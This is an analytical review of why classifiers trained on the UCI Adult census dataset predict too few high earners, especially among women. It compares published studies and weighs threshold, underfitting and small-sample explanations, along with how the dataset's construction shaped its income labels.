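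Gradient boosting was the most accurate of the four models on average, and the neural network was the least accurate despite tuning. The disparate impact by sex was lower in each model's predictions than in the labels, so all four models had a lower underestimation score for women than for men, whether or not they also underpredicted the high-income rate for men. The result was less uniform for race, where the decision tree did not lower the disparate impact.

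The models' true positive and true negative rates by sex appear only in box plots, without exact figures in the text. Within each sex, the models were more accurate on low earners than on high earners, and the gap was clearly larger among women. Chen and colleagues' forest gives a sense of how large these gaps can be. It correctly classified 97% of low-earning women and 55% of high-earning women, a difference of 42 points. For men the figures were 89% and 61%, a difference of 28 points.

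Besse and colleagues included the sex column in their models' inputs, while Cooper and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not. This should matter little for the comparison, because accuracy and disparate impact barely changed when Besse and colleagues reran three of their models without the column.

### How far the rates move between training runs

A single published rate could be due to chance in which rows were used for training. In Cooper and colleagues' repeated runs on Adult, the predicted rates had a standard deviation across the ten splits of 0.2 to 0.4 points for women and 0.4 to 0.5 points for men. The logistic regressions' shortfall of 3.2 points for women is about ten times the spread in women's predicted rates.

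Each of those ten values is an average over 101 models, so results from a single trained model would vary more. The figures show that the average behaviour of a type of model on Adult is stable, but any one model may land more than half a point from that average.

The labels of individual people are much less stable. Cooper and colleagues measure this with what they call self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different resamples give the same person the same label. If B₁ of B models label a person a high earner and B₀ label the person a low earner, it is

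self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A value of 1 means all the models agree, and a value near 0.5 means they split evenly, so the label is close to a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues set a minimum of 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 have to agree on a person's label to reach it.

For logistic regression, 1.8% of women and 4.4% of men fell below that minimum. For random forests it was 11.2% of women and 28.4% of men, and for decision trees 18.2% and 37.7%. More than a third of the men could easily have received the opposite label from a different tree, but the trees' overall rate for men moved by only about half a point from split to split because changes in one direction largely cancel those in the other. The instability therefore has little effect on an estimate of how many people earn over $50,000, but it could change the decision for an applicant whose loan depends on one tree.

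Averaging removes much of the instability but also brings back the shortfall. In one experiment, Cooper and colleagues replaced each single tree with a majority vote of 51 trees, trained 101 such groups, and did not label anyone on whom the groups disagreed too much. Of the remaining people, they labelled 7.8% of women and 27.7% of men as high earners, while the errors imply observed rates of 10.6% and 30.6%. The single trees had slightly overpredicted high earners, whereas the groups underpredicted them by 26% for women and 9% for men. The error rate fell from 10.8% to 6.6% for women and from 23.1% to 17.5% for men.

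Part of this change could come from leaving out the hard cases, who were 3.4% of women and 6.9% of men. That cannot fully explain the change for women, because even if the groups had labelled all the excluded women high earners, the predicted high-income rate for women would have been 10.9%, below the about 11.4% observed among all women in the test sets.

Cooper and colleagues argue that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets comes from training only a few models, and that it mostly disappears after this kind of averaging. Adult is one of their two exceptions. The difference between women and men remains there, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the pattern in the other studies.

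### A reported disparate impact of 0.47

One published result seems to contradict the rest. In *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) measured two ordinary models for comparison with their method for making neural networks treat groups more equally. Logistic regression was 84% accurate with a disparate impact of 0.47, and the neural network was 82% accurate with a disparate impact of 0.37. Both disparate impacts are above the labels' 0.36, and the 0.47 would mean that logistic regression considerably narrowed the proportional gap between women and men.

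The table also gives error rates, which allow a check. Logistic regression correctly labelled 80% of high-earning women and 71% of high-earning men, and wrongly labelled 5% of low-earning women and 18% of low-earning men. The study used the 45,222 rows without missing values, so Mihalache's observed rates of 11.4% and 31.4% should be close to the right ones. They give

women: 0.80 × 11.4% + 0.05 × 88.6% ≈ 13.5%

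men: 0.71 × 31.4% + 0.18 × 68.6% ≈ 34.6%

and a disparate impact of 0.39. Rounding in the error rates could raise this to 0.41 at most. The neural network's error rates likewise imply about 0.32 instead of 0.37, and the methods for reducing bias in the same table show mismatches in the same direction.

Neither preprocessing nor the threshold can explain the mismatch between the error rates and the disparate impact. Using different input columns or a lower threshold would change the predictions, and both measures would then change together. At least one of the two measures must therefore come from a different calculation or different rows. The error rates reproduce the reported accuracy to within rounding, so the disparate impact is more doubtful.

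The error rates, if right, also imply something odd: logistic regression overpredicted high income for both sexes, by about 19% for women and 10% for men. A threshold below 0.5 could produce this, but Risser and colleagues report a threshold of 0.5 for their networks and used scikit-learn's default for logistic regression, which is also 0.5. Besse and colleagues, who include Risser and Loubes, prepared the data in much the same way, but their logistic regression had a lower disparate impact than the labels. In Cooper and colleagues' study, logistic regression identified about 52% of high-earning women, far below 80%. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 0.47 is weak evidence that logistic regression can favour women on Adult.

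### The results side by side

The table below includes only results that can be put on the same scale, so it omits those of Risser and colleagues. Each underestimation score uses the observed rate for that study's own version of the data. The predicted rates for Chen and colleagues and the observed rates for Cooper and colleagues were calculated from their error rates. A dash marks a figure that isn't in the text and can't be calculated from the error rates.

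| Study and model | Women: predicted (observed) | Men: predicted (observed) | Women's score | Men's score | Predicted disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and Delany, gradient boosting, 5 trees | 6% (11%) | – | about 0.55 | – | – |
| Cooper and colleagues, logistic regression | 8.2% (11.4%) | 26.5% (31.7%) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Chen and colleagues, random forest | 9.0% (10.9%) | 26.4% (30.6%) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
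| Cooper and colleagues, random forest | 9.8% (11.4%) | 29.8% (31.7%) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Cooper and colleagues, decision tree | 12.1% (11.5%) | 32.4% (31.7%) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Besse and colleagues, four models | – | – | – | – | below 0.36 |
| Mihalache, three models | – | – | – | – | 0.30 to 0.41 |

All of these models learned only from Adult's rows. Tabular foundation models train on many other tables first, and large language models can guess a person's income from a written description, so both bring in patterns from outside the dataset. Their rates cannot be predicted from the table and have to be measured separately.

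The two random forests' predicted high-income rates for men differ by more than three percentage points, several times the spread that Cooper and colleagues found between splits. Different observed rates account for only about one point of that gap. The rest probably reflects settings such as tree size, which Chen and colleagues tuned on the Adult data and Cooper and colleagues fixed in advance. A statement that "random forests underpredict women's incomes by a quarter" should therefore include the settings used.

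## Why classifiers predict too few high earners

Researchers have blamed the shortfall in predicted high earners on the decision threshold of 0.5, on models that are too simple, and on having too few similar people for a model to learn each pattern from. The threshold explanation has the best support. Overly simple models make the shortfall worse, mostly because fewer of their scores exceed the threshold. The small-sample explanation has serious problems.

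### Logistic regression scores have the right average

Logistic regression is a good place to start because its scores obey an exact rule. Training picks the weights under which the recorded labels are most probable. Let y be 1 for a high earner and 0 for a low earner, let p be the person's score, and let x be the person's value in one column. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, derives a condition that the best weights must meet for every column:

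sum of x × (y − p) over all training rows = 0

The model's intercept, or starting value, acts as a column that equals 1 for everyone. For that column the condition becomes "sum of y = sum of p", so the scores add up to the number of high earners. If another column equals 1 for women and 0 for men, the men drop out of its sum, and the women's scores must add up to the number of high-earning women. Adult's training file has 1,179 high earners among 10,771 women, so the women's average score is 10.9%, exactly their observed rate. The remaining 6,662 high earners are men, so the men's scores must add up to 6,662, an average of 30.6%.

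*The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) discusses the same rule in insurance, where a fitted model's prices should add up to the losses in the data. The rule follows from the fitting procedure, so it holds even if logistic regression is a poor model of how incomes arise. But it depends on the S-shaped curve that turns the weighted sum into a score, and generally fails for models with a different curve.

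A penalty on large weights also breaks the rule, though often only slightly. With scikit-learn's default settings, the sum of the women's scores is off by the size of the sex column's weight. If that weight were −1, the scores would add up to 1,180 instead of 1,179. Leaving out the sex column, as many studies do, removes the guarantee for women and men as whole groups. The guarantee still holds for any group with its own column, such as Adult's husbands and wives.

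### Cutting at 0.5 creates the shortfall

If the average score for each sex matches its observed high-income rate, any shortfall in predicted high earners on the training data must come from converting scores into labels. The table below shows how this happens with made-up scores for 100 women and 100 men.

| Group | People | Score | Actual high earners | Labelled high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
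| Women | 80 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| Women | 15 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Women | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| All women | 100 | 0.11 on average | 11 | 5 |
| Men | 50 | 0.06 | 3 | 0 |
| Men | 25 | 0.28 | 7 | 0 |
| Men | 25 | 0.80 | 20 | 25 |
| All men | 100 | 0.30 on average | 30 | 25 |

The scores in the table are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the people who score 0.20 are high earners, and likewise for the other scores. The average scores match the observed high-income rates of 11% for women and 30% for men. But the classifier labels only 5% of the women and 25% of the men as high earners, which is 55% and 17% below the observed rates.

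The threshold rounds every score to 0 or 1. Rounding down loses the high earners among the low scorers, and rounding up adds low earners among the high scorers. For scores with the right average,

observed high earners − predicted high earners = (sum of the scores below 0.5) − (sum of 1 − score for the scores above 0.5)

The net loss from rounding is 7 − 1 = 6 high earners for the women and 10 − 5 = 5 for the men. Rounding down removes more high earners among the men, but rounding up the 25 men above the threshold offsets half of that loss. The men's remaining loss is also out of 30 high earners, compared with 11 for the women.

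A classifier built to make as few errors as possible should label all 15 women who score 0.20 as low earners, because this mislabels three of them, whereas labelling them all high earners would mislabel 12.

Real scores could have the right average and still be wrong for particular people. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) checked for this on Adult in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They trained logistic regression on 80% of the rows, sorted people into ten bands by score, and compared the observed high-income rates of women and men in each band. Scores are calibrated if about 30% of the people who score 0.3 are high earners, and likewise for every other score. The scores were close to calibrated for both sexes. Without the sex column the match was slightly worse, but the confidence intervals for women and men still overlapped in every band.

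They also prove that this is what to expect from any model that predicts well. If a group makes up a share s of the population, then

average calibration error for the group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / (κ × s))

Here the excess loss is the model's loss minus the loss of the best possible scores that use both the features and the sex column, and κ is a constant that depends on the training loss function. The bound is looser for smaller groups, so it is about 1.4 times as large for women, who make up a third of Adult, as for men.

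Calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5 would produce shortfalls much like the 28% for women and 16% for men in Cooper and colleagues' logistic regressions. But the calibration results and the predicted rates come from different models, so they don't establish exactly how much of the shortfall is due to the threshold. Anyone with a trained classifier can measure the threshold's contribution by averaging the classifier's scores for each sex. The contribution is the amount by which the average score exceeds the predicted rate, counted only up to the observed rate.

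### The most accurate classifier underpredicts too

A classifier can therefore predict too few high earners without any flaw in the model. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. They call it "bias amplification" when a classifier predicts the common outcome more often than it occurs, which on Adult means predicting too many low earners.

Their proof covers a simplified world in which each feature follows a bell curve for high earners and another for low earners, with the same spread, and the features are independent within each class. The most accurate possible classifier then depends on two numbers. One is the observed rate r. The other is D, the distance between the average high earner and the average low earner, measured in standard deviations after combining all the features. Rewritten for high earners, the formula is

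predicted rate = r × Φ(D/2 − g/D) + (1 − r) × Φ(−D/2 − g/D), where g = ln((1 − r)/r)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Putting in Adult's observed rates gives this table.

| Distance D | Women: predicted rate (shortfall) | Men: predicted rate (shortfall) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% (91%) | 17.7% (42%) |
| 2 | 7.0% (35%) | 27.4% (10%) |
| 3 | 9.9% (10%) | 29.7% (2%) |

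The table is only a rough guide because Adult's features are mostly categories and are far from independent. In the table, women have the larger shortfall at every distance, even though the features separate high earners from low earners equally well in both sexes. Women's lower observed high-income rate is therefore enough to produce the larger shortfall. Both shortfalls shrink as the features become more informative, and the formula gives no shortfall at r = 0.5.

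Leino and colleagues also looked for the effect in four small real datasets where this type of classifier beat logistic regression. In a drug use dataset, with D = 0.86 and 78% of people in the common class, the classifier overpredicted that class by 12 percentage points. In a breast cancer dataset, with D = 1.81 and 63% in the common class, it overpredicted by 2 points. They call this part of bias amplification unavoidable because any change that removes it makes the classifier less accurate.

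### Leaves without a majority

Decision trees apply the threshold leaf by leaf. A tree labels everyone in a leaf a high earner if more than half of the leaf's training rows are high earners. In *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello work out how often that would happen if high earners landed in leaves at random. For a leaf of five women, at a rate of 11%, the chance of three or more high earners is

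10 × 0.11³ × 0.89² + 5 × 0.11⁴ × 0.89 + 0.11⁵ ≈ 1.1%

Suppose each leaf of a decision tree held five randomly drawn people of the same sex and predicted the majority's income class. At high-income rates of about 11% for women and 30% for men, the tree would label only 1.1% of women and 16.3% of men as high earners, a shortfall of 90% for women and 46% for men.

These figures are far too large for a real tree, because they assume that the leaves carry no information about income. A tree's splits are chosen to separate high earners from low earners, and if they did so completely, no leaf would be mixed and the shortfall would be zero. The calculation still gives the right direction and shows why the shortfall is worse when the observed rate is lower.

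O'Neill and Costello add that the chance of a majority of high earners keeps falling as leaves grow. This is true among odd sizes: for women, the chance is 3.4% with three rows, 1.1% with five and 0.4% with seven. Even sizes have a lower chance than the odd sizes next to them because a tie is not a majority. With two rows, for example, the chance is only 1.2%.

With a single row per leaf, the chance equals the observed rate and the shortfall disappears. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that deep trees predicted slightly too many high earners. A tree that keeps splitting ends up with leaves whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1, so rounding them at the threshold changes little. Averaging many trees produces scores in between. If 30 of 100 trees label a woman a high earner, her score is 0.3 and she gets a low-income label. Rounding such scores down would explain why the shortfall returned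 when Cooper and colleagues replaced single trees with majority votes.

### Underfitting

Cunningham and Delany attribute the shortfall to underfitting, an idea they take from Kamishima and colleagues. Kamishima's group listed underestimation as one of three causes of unfair predictions, along with dependence between the outcome and sex and unfair sampling or labelling, and described it as the state of a classifier that has not yet converged. Cunningham and Delany extend the idea to any classifier too simple for its data. Such a classifier learns strong patterns but misses subtle ones, including those that identify high earners in a group with few of them.

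In the worked example, suppose a simpler model cannot tell apart the women who scored 0.20 and those who scored 0.80. It would give all 20 of them the average, 0.35. The women's average score would still be 11%, but no woman would cross the 0.5 threshold, so their predicted rate would fall from 5% to zero. If the model instead merged the men who scored 0.28 and 0.80, all 50 would score 0.54 and the predicted rate for men would rise to 50%. Underfitting pulls scores together, which lowers the predicted rate if they end up below the threshold and raises it if they end up above. When a group has few high earners, they usually end up below.

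A penalty heavy enough to shrink every coefficient except the intercept to zero would give everyone in Adult a score of 0.24. The women's average score would be more than twice their observed rate, yet the model would label nobody a high earner. An underfitted model can therefore overestimate women's chances of a high income while predicting too few high earners among them.

#### Tests on other data

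On Adult, Cunningham and Delany found that a boosting model with 5 trees underpredicted high earners more than one with 50, which fits the underfitting explanation. Most of their other evidence comes from three other datasets. On the criminal reoffending data, both their small and their large decision tree underpredicted reoffending. The small tree was more accurate on new records but had the larger shortfall. Its shortfall was particularly large for white defendants, 39% of whom reoffended, compared with 48% of other defendants.

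Cunningham and Delany added an invented minority group to the datasets on students and wholesale customers. They assigned rows to it at random, choosing 15% of those with the desirable outcome and 30% of the rest. In the student data, 26% of rows have the desirable outcome, so the rate is about 15% inside the group and 30% outside it, close to the pattern in Adult. For comparison, they built a second version in which the group contained 30% of the rows with each outcome.

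Of the seven classifiers compared, four underpredicted, including the neural network. A heavy penalty on the network's large weights led to strong underprediction in both datasets. The invented group's underestimation score stayed close to the score for the whole dataset when the group was equally common in both outcomes, but was worse when the group was scarce among the desirable outcomes.

The penalty experiment is the cleaner test because only the penalty changes along each curve, but it is very small. The invented group has about 16 students with the desirable outcome, and two-thirds of the rows went into the test set, so the network trained on about five such students.

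Blanzeisky and Cunningham ran larger experiments on artificial data, with 5,000 invented university applicants, half from a favoured group and half from a disfavoured one. Each applicant had an IQ between 80 and 120 and an SAT score that depended on IQ and on group, and admission depended on the SAT score. They trained the same seven types of classifier on 70% of the applicants and changed one thing at a time:

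- They added random noise to the numeric columns. The noisier the columns, the more the classifiers underpredicted admissions for the disfavoured group.
- For the four types that allow direct control (decision tree, gradient boosting, neural network and logistic regression), they tightened the regularization. Underprediction grew with it.
- They varied the share of applicants admitted from 10% to 30%, and a second quantity, "feature incidence", from 10% to 50%. Underprediction was worst when both were at their lowest. Their text describes feature incidence as how well the data represents the group, but their formula defines it as the group's admission rate, so the experiment does not clearly separate a small group from a group with few successes.

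Noise reduces the distance D between successful and unsuccessful applicants, and under Leino and colleagues' formula a smaller D gives a larger shortfall even for the best possible classifier. The noise result can therefore be explained without underfitting. Blanzeisky and Cunningham, however, interpret it as underfitting, reasoning that noisy data forces the modeller to choose a simpler model. The regularization experiment is better evidence for underfitting because the data stayed the same.

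#### When regularization helps

Regularization can also reduce overprediction of the common class. Leino and colleagues applied an L1 penalty, which can set weights to exactly zero, to logistic regression on eight datasets with many features. They chose its strength to minimize overprediction without harming accuracy. Overprediction fell from 47 to 28 percentage points on a prostate cancer dataset, and from 47 to 33 on one about smokers. The two classes were almost equally common in both datasets, so the original models were overpredicting for reasons other than the threshold.

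On a colon cancer dataset, the excess rose from 23.1 to 35.5 points. The common class makes up 64.5% of the rows, so an excess of 35.5 points means the penalized model put every row in that class. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested logistic regression on Adult with L1 penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties made the scores less accurate and widened the difference between groups at the same score. A strong penalty can therefore cause errors in the scores, in addition to the effect of the threshold.

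### Training that stops too early

A flexible model can also underfit because training ends too soon, which is closer to what Kamishima's group had in mind. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how this happens in *When majority rules, minority loses*. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the total error. Bachoc and colleagues split that total into the error on a majority and the error on a small minority. The minority contributes so little that nearly every step would also suit the majority alone. Training can therefore first reach what they call a stereotypical predictor, a model that fits the majority and ignores the minority. The best model for everybody is close by, but the error falls so gradually on the way there that training takes a long time to reach it.

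They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight x. The majority's error is x²/2, which is smallest at 0, and the minority's is δ(x − c)²/2, which is smallest at c. The small number δ reflects the minority's size. The total is smallest at

x = δc / (1 + δ)

which is just under 0.01c when δ = 0.01. Starting from −2c with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the stereotypical value. By their formula it needs roughly another 450 to cover 99% of the tiny remaining distance. A modeller who watches only the total error would see almost no improvement in that second phase and might well stop.

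In one of their experiments, they trained TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, on Adult, with high-income women (3% of the training rows) as the minority. TabNet needed 416% more passes through the training data to classify 90% of these women correctly than to reach 90% accuracy overall.

That figure is for women in the network's training data, so memorizing them would count as success. A second experiment shows why this matters. Bachoc and colleagues trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, on Adult and recorded its results as they added trees.

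| Stage of training | High-income women found, training data | High-income women found, test data | Overall test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 55% | 53% | 86.8% |
| Second measurement | 67% | 60% | 86.8% |
| Last measurement | 85% | 60% | 85.8% |

Between the first and second measurements, the model learned patterns that carried over to the test data, where it found seven more of every hundred high-earning women without losing accuracy. After that, it was memorizing the training rows. Stopping early can therefore explain a modest part of the shortfall for women, but not why XGBoost still missed 40% of high-earning women after much longer training. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but their test results on Adult support that only up to a point.

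The figures also leave out false positives by sex, so the predicted rates at each stage are unknown.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They define bias amplification slightly differently. They say a single model trained on everyone amplifies bias if its gap in test error between groups is wider than it would be with a separate model for each group. They find that there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding this, and that larger models do not remove every difference in test error between groups.

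### Small samples

O'Neill and Costello's main explanation is different. They argue that a model bases each prediction on the training rows that resemble the new person, and that because there are usually few such rows, the model should draw cautious conclusions from them. If 4 out of 4 similar people are high earners, that is too little evidence to conclude that everyone like them is.

The cautious estimate is the rule of succession. After seeing K high earners in a sample of N people, and knowing nothing else, the best estimate of the underlying rate is

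(K + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule follows from treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing the sample. Suppose all four people in a sample are high earners. A rate p produces that result with probability p⁴, so the average rate, weighted by that probability, is the integral of p⁵ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p⁴ over the same range. That is (1/6) / (1/5) = 5/6, or about 0.83, which matches the rule. O'Neill and Costello confirm the rule by simulation, drawing 10,000 random rates and recording which ones produced each sample.

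To apply it, they imagine 100 people, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. In each group 20% are high earners, and one combination of features identifies high earners perfectly. Sixteen people in the majority have that combination, and so do four in the minority. The estimated probability of a high income for someone with the combination is

majority: (16 + 1) / (16 + 2) = 0.94

minority: (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.83

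Multiplying each by the 20% who have the combination gives predicted rates of about 19% and 17%, compared with an observed rate of 20% in both groups. The two groups differ only in size, yet the smaller one has the larger shortfall. O'Neill and Costello report shortfalls of 6% and 25%, but the second is 17% without rounding.

They then repeat the exercise with Adult's proportions and get a fall of 3% for men and 25% for women, which they say describes the classifier's predictions well enough. The women's figure matches the one they report for the random forest, but in the same set of tables they report a fall of 17% for men. The effect is also this large only because the sample is small. With 1,179 high-earning women sharing one perfect combination, the rule would lower the estimate by less than a tenth of one percent.

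#### The test on subsets

O'Neill and Costello tested the idea on more than 70 subsets of Adult and COMPAS. They split each dataset on every yes-or-no column, for example into people who had never married and everyone else. They kept a split if the smaller half had at least 100 members and both halves contained cases of the outcome. For each half, they compared a scikit-learn decision tree's predicted rate with the observed rate. They checked how strongly the gap correlated with a measure that combines the observed rate with the amount of data in rare combinations of features.

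The combined measure had a correlation of 0.56 on Adult and 0.85 on COMPAS. The observed rate alone had a correlation of 0.50 on Adult and 0.86 on COMPAS, so adding the small-sample term improves the correlation only on Adult. Based on the squared correlations, the observed rate accounts for 25% of the variation between Adult subsets, and adding the term raises that to 31%.

Under the threshold explanation, the shortfall also depends on the observed rate, so most of the correlation is not evidence for small samples over the threshold. The 70 subsets also overlap heavily, because every person appears in one half of every split, so they are much weaker evidence than 70 separate subsets would be. O'Neill and Costello attribute the COMPAS pattern mainly to social bias in the data and conclude that small samples are not a major contributor there, although their correlation is highest on COMPAS.

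#### Objections

Standard decision trees do not use the rule of succession. A scikit-learn tree scores a leaf by its raw proportion, so a leaf with 4 high earners out of 4 gets 1.0 instead of the 0.83 that the rule would give. O'Neill and Costello show what a cautious statistician would infer from the leaf, which differs from what the program they tested calculates.

Even if a tree used the rule, its labels would not change. Both 0.94 and 0.83 are above 0.5, so the classifier would label all 20 people with the telltale combination as high earners, and the shortfall would be zero in both groups. The same holds for any leaf, because the rule moves estimates towards 0.5 but never across it. The estimate (K + 1) / (N + 2) is greater than one half exactly when 2K + 2 > N + 2, which simplifies to K > N/2.

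The rule could still matter when adding up scores instead of counting labels, but that sum must include the people without the combination, whom the example leaves out. The minority has 16 of them, none a high earner, and the rule gives each a probability of 1/18. Together they add 0.9 expected high earners to the 3.3 among the four people with the combination, for a total of 4.2, slightly more than the true 4. The majority's total is 16.1, against a true 16, so the rule underpredicts neither group once everyone is included.

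O'Neill and Costello's formula also implies that better predictors cause more underprediction, because the rule moves an estimate furthest when the sample proportion is near 1. They call this result troubling. The threshold explanation implies the reverse, as the table for different distances showed. Blanzeisky and Cunningham's noise experiment compares the two directly and supports the threshold explanation, because their classifiers underpredicted more as the predictors got worse.

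### Weak features

Scarce data can also distort predicted labels when many features are only weakly related to the outcome. In the second half of their paper, Leino and colleagues generated artificial data with two strong features, one pointing to each class, and many weak features that all pointed to the same class. They made the two classes equally common, so the best possible classifier would show no bias. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few rows at a time, gave the weak features too much weight. Together, these features made it overpredict the class they pointed to, by 24 percentage points when there were 1,000 of them.

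The excess shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, because the weights of the weak features gradually fell to their proper size. It also depended on the training method. L-BFGS, scikit-learn's default for logistic regression, produced an excess in fewer of the cases tested, and that excess was smaller.

Leino and colleagues did not test Adult, which is much less favourable to the effect because it has more than 30,000 training rows and roughly 100 columns after the categories become yes-or-no features. The effect is more likely to matter when a study trains on a small sample of Adult or adds hundreds of combined features. A modeller can check for it by training on more and more rows and seeing whether the shortfall shrinks.

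## What the dataset's composition contributes

A decision threshold of 0.5 causes a larger shortfall in a group with few high earners, so anything that lowers women's observed rate in Adult tends to widen their shortfall. That rate depends partly on how Becker and Kohavi built the dataset. The $50,000 income cut-off has the clearest effect, because it leaves only one woman in nine above it. Very few wives passed Becker's filter, which makes marital status a strong clue to a person's sex. The two-to-one ratio of men to women matters much less, and removing the sex column from a classifier's inputs changes almost nothing.

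### Who passed the filter

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Becker kept people who were over 16, worked more than 0 hours a week, had a survey weight above 1, and had an adjusted gross income above $100. Fabris and colleagues note that the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the US population, and they call the later filtering somewhat arbitrary.

A survey weight is the number of people in the population whom one row represents. Analysts need the weights to draw conclusions about the country because the survey samples some groups more heavily than others, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), the page for a sister dataset. Adult's observed rates of 30.4% and 10.9% are unweighted shares of rows, so the rates among American workers may differ. This does not distort the shortfall, because a classifier's predicted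 rate comes from the same unweighted rows.

The treatment of married people matters more. The table below splits the training file by its relationship column. It counts everyone labelled Husband as a man and everyone labelled Wife as a woman, which is wrong for only a handful of rows.

| Group | People | High earners | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 13,193 | 5,918 | 44.9% |
| Other men | 8,597 | 744 | 8.7% |
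| Wives | 1,568 | 745 | 47.5% |
| Other women | 9,203 | 434 | 4.7% |

The dataset contains more than eight husbands for each wife, which work patterns cannot explain. In the mid-1990s, about 60% of married American women and 77% of married men had a job or were looking for one, so a sample of workers should contain about 1.3 husbands for each wife.

The income condition is the most likely explanation. Adjusted gross income is income from taxable sources minus items such as alimony and some retirement contributions. According to IPUMS CPS, a project that republishes the survey's files with documentation, the figures come from a Census Bureau model that simulates tax returns. The survey's interviewers did not ask for adjusted gross income. Married couples usually file one return together, and IPUMS CPS's *FEDTAX* describes the model's tax figure as the liability of an individual or of a couple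 filing jointly. A Census Bureau working paper on the 2004 version of the model likewise describes calculating adjusted gross income for each tax filing unit.

For Adult, it matters which spouse's row holds the couple's income. According to IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the documentation for this variable from 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the filing unit. This could mean that only the head's row holds the couple's income and the other spouse's row holds zero, so the $100 condition would delete the other spouse. It could also mean that both rows hold the same value, so both spouses would pass.

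The counts of husbands and wives fit the explanation that the filter removed most wives. So does a 2010 note by Daniel Feenberg for NBER, an economics research organisation. He reports that the survey files for most years contain 25,000 to 42,000 tax filers with an adjusted gross income of zero, which is about the number of married couples in the survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1999*, interviewers reached about 50,000 households that month, and a little over half of American households included a married couple. Feenberg does not explain the zeros, though, and none of these documents mentions Adult. The explanation is therefore an inference from the documentation and the counts.

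### Whose income the label records

Adult's income label may have the same problem as the filter, because it also came from adjusted gross income, according to the KDD dataset's documentation. The KDD dataset comes from the 1994 and 1995 rounds of the same survey but uses each person's own total income, so it offers a check on Adult.

Le Quy and colleagues count 10.0% of men and 2.5% of women in the KDD dataset above $50,000. Those rates cover people of all ages, including children and others without jobs. The rates among workers alone would match Adult's only if just a third of the KDD dataset's men and boys and a quarter of its women and girls were workers. Nearly half of all Americans had jobs at the time, so Adult's rates look too high to be the shares of workers whose own income exceeded $50,000. They make sense if a married person's label reflects the couple's joint income.

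If so, some of the "high-earning women" in Adult are women whose husbands earned most of the money, and some husbands are labelled high-earning because of their wives' pay. This would explain why wives in the table have a slightly higher observed rate than husbands. The shortfall still measures how well a classifier reproduces Adult's labels, but it is a weaker measure of how well the classifier would recognise women who earn a lot themselves.

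The table also shows where the difference between the sexes comes from. Women's observed rate is low because wives are only 15% of the women, while husbands are 61% of the men. If wives made up the same share of women as husbands do of men, and each group's rate stayed the same, the women's observed rate would be

0.605 × 47.5% + 0.395 × 4.7% ≈ 30.6%

which equals the men's rate in the training file. This does not mean that a fuller sample would show equal incomes. The missing wives might have had much lower incomes than those who remain, especially if each label recorded one person's earnings. The KDD dataset, which does use personal income, has a disparate impact of 0.25, worse than Adult's 0.36. Part of that difference arises because fewer women than men had jobs.

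The shortage of wives may also help explain why classifiers miss more high-earning women. Husbands and wives have observed rates close to 50%, so a degree or a managerial job can be enough to lift a married person's score above the decision threshold. Other people have observed rates of 5% or 9% and need much stronger evidence, such as a large capital gain. About 37% of high-earning women are in this second group, compared with 11% of high-earning men. Computing the shortfall separately for wives and other women would test this explanation.

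### Equal numbers of women and men

Adult has about two men for each woman, so a classifier might learn men's patterns better because it trains on more of them. Besse and colleagues tested this by drawing 16,192 men at random from the 32,650, to match the number of women. They then repeated their ten-fold cross-validation with logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting. The results followed very similar trends to those from the full data, and the disparate impact for women was still lower in the models' predictions than in the labels.

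Removing men at random leaves the men's observed rate almost unchanged, so the observed disparate impact stays near 0.36. Because the predicted disparate impact also stayed about the same, the ratio of the women's underestimation score to the men's must have stayed roughly the same too. The experiment cannot show whether both scores rose or fell together. They may have, because removing men reduces the share of high earners in the whole dataset from 23.9% to about 20.7%, and a heavily regularized model pulls everyone's score towards that overall share.

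The experiment changed women's share of the rows without adding any women, so it does not show whether a larger sample of women would help. Both versions included all 1,769 high-earning women. Chen and colleagues' learning curves, described earlier, suggest that more rows would narrow the gap in missed high earners without closing it.

If the threshold explanation is right, training on equal numbers of women and men should also have little effect, because a woman whose record gives her a 20% chance of a high income gets a low-income label however many men are in the training data.

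### The $50,000 cut-off

Adult records only whether a person's income is above the cut-off, so moving the cut-off requires the original incomes. Ding and colleagues found them by tracing the dataset to the March 1994 survey supplement and rebuilding it from the survey's files. They matched Adult's columns one at a time, searching more than 400 survey variables for candidates. They accepted a variable only if every row in Adult exactly matched a survey record on that variable and all those accepted before it.

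"Retiring Adult" reports exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 columns and a very close one for native country. It reports no match for the survey weight, so Becker's condition on that column could not be applied. This probably explains why the paper's version, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original.

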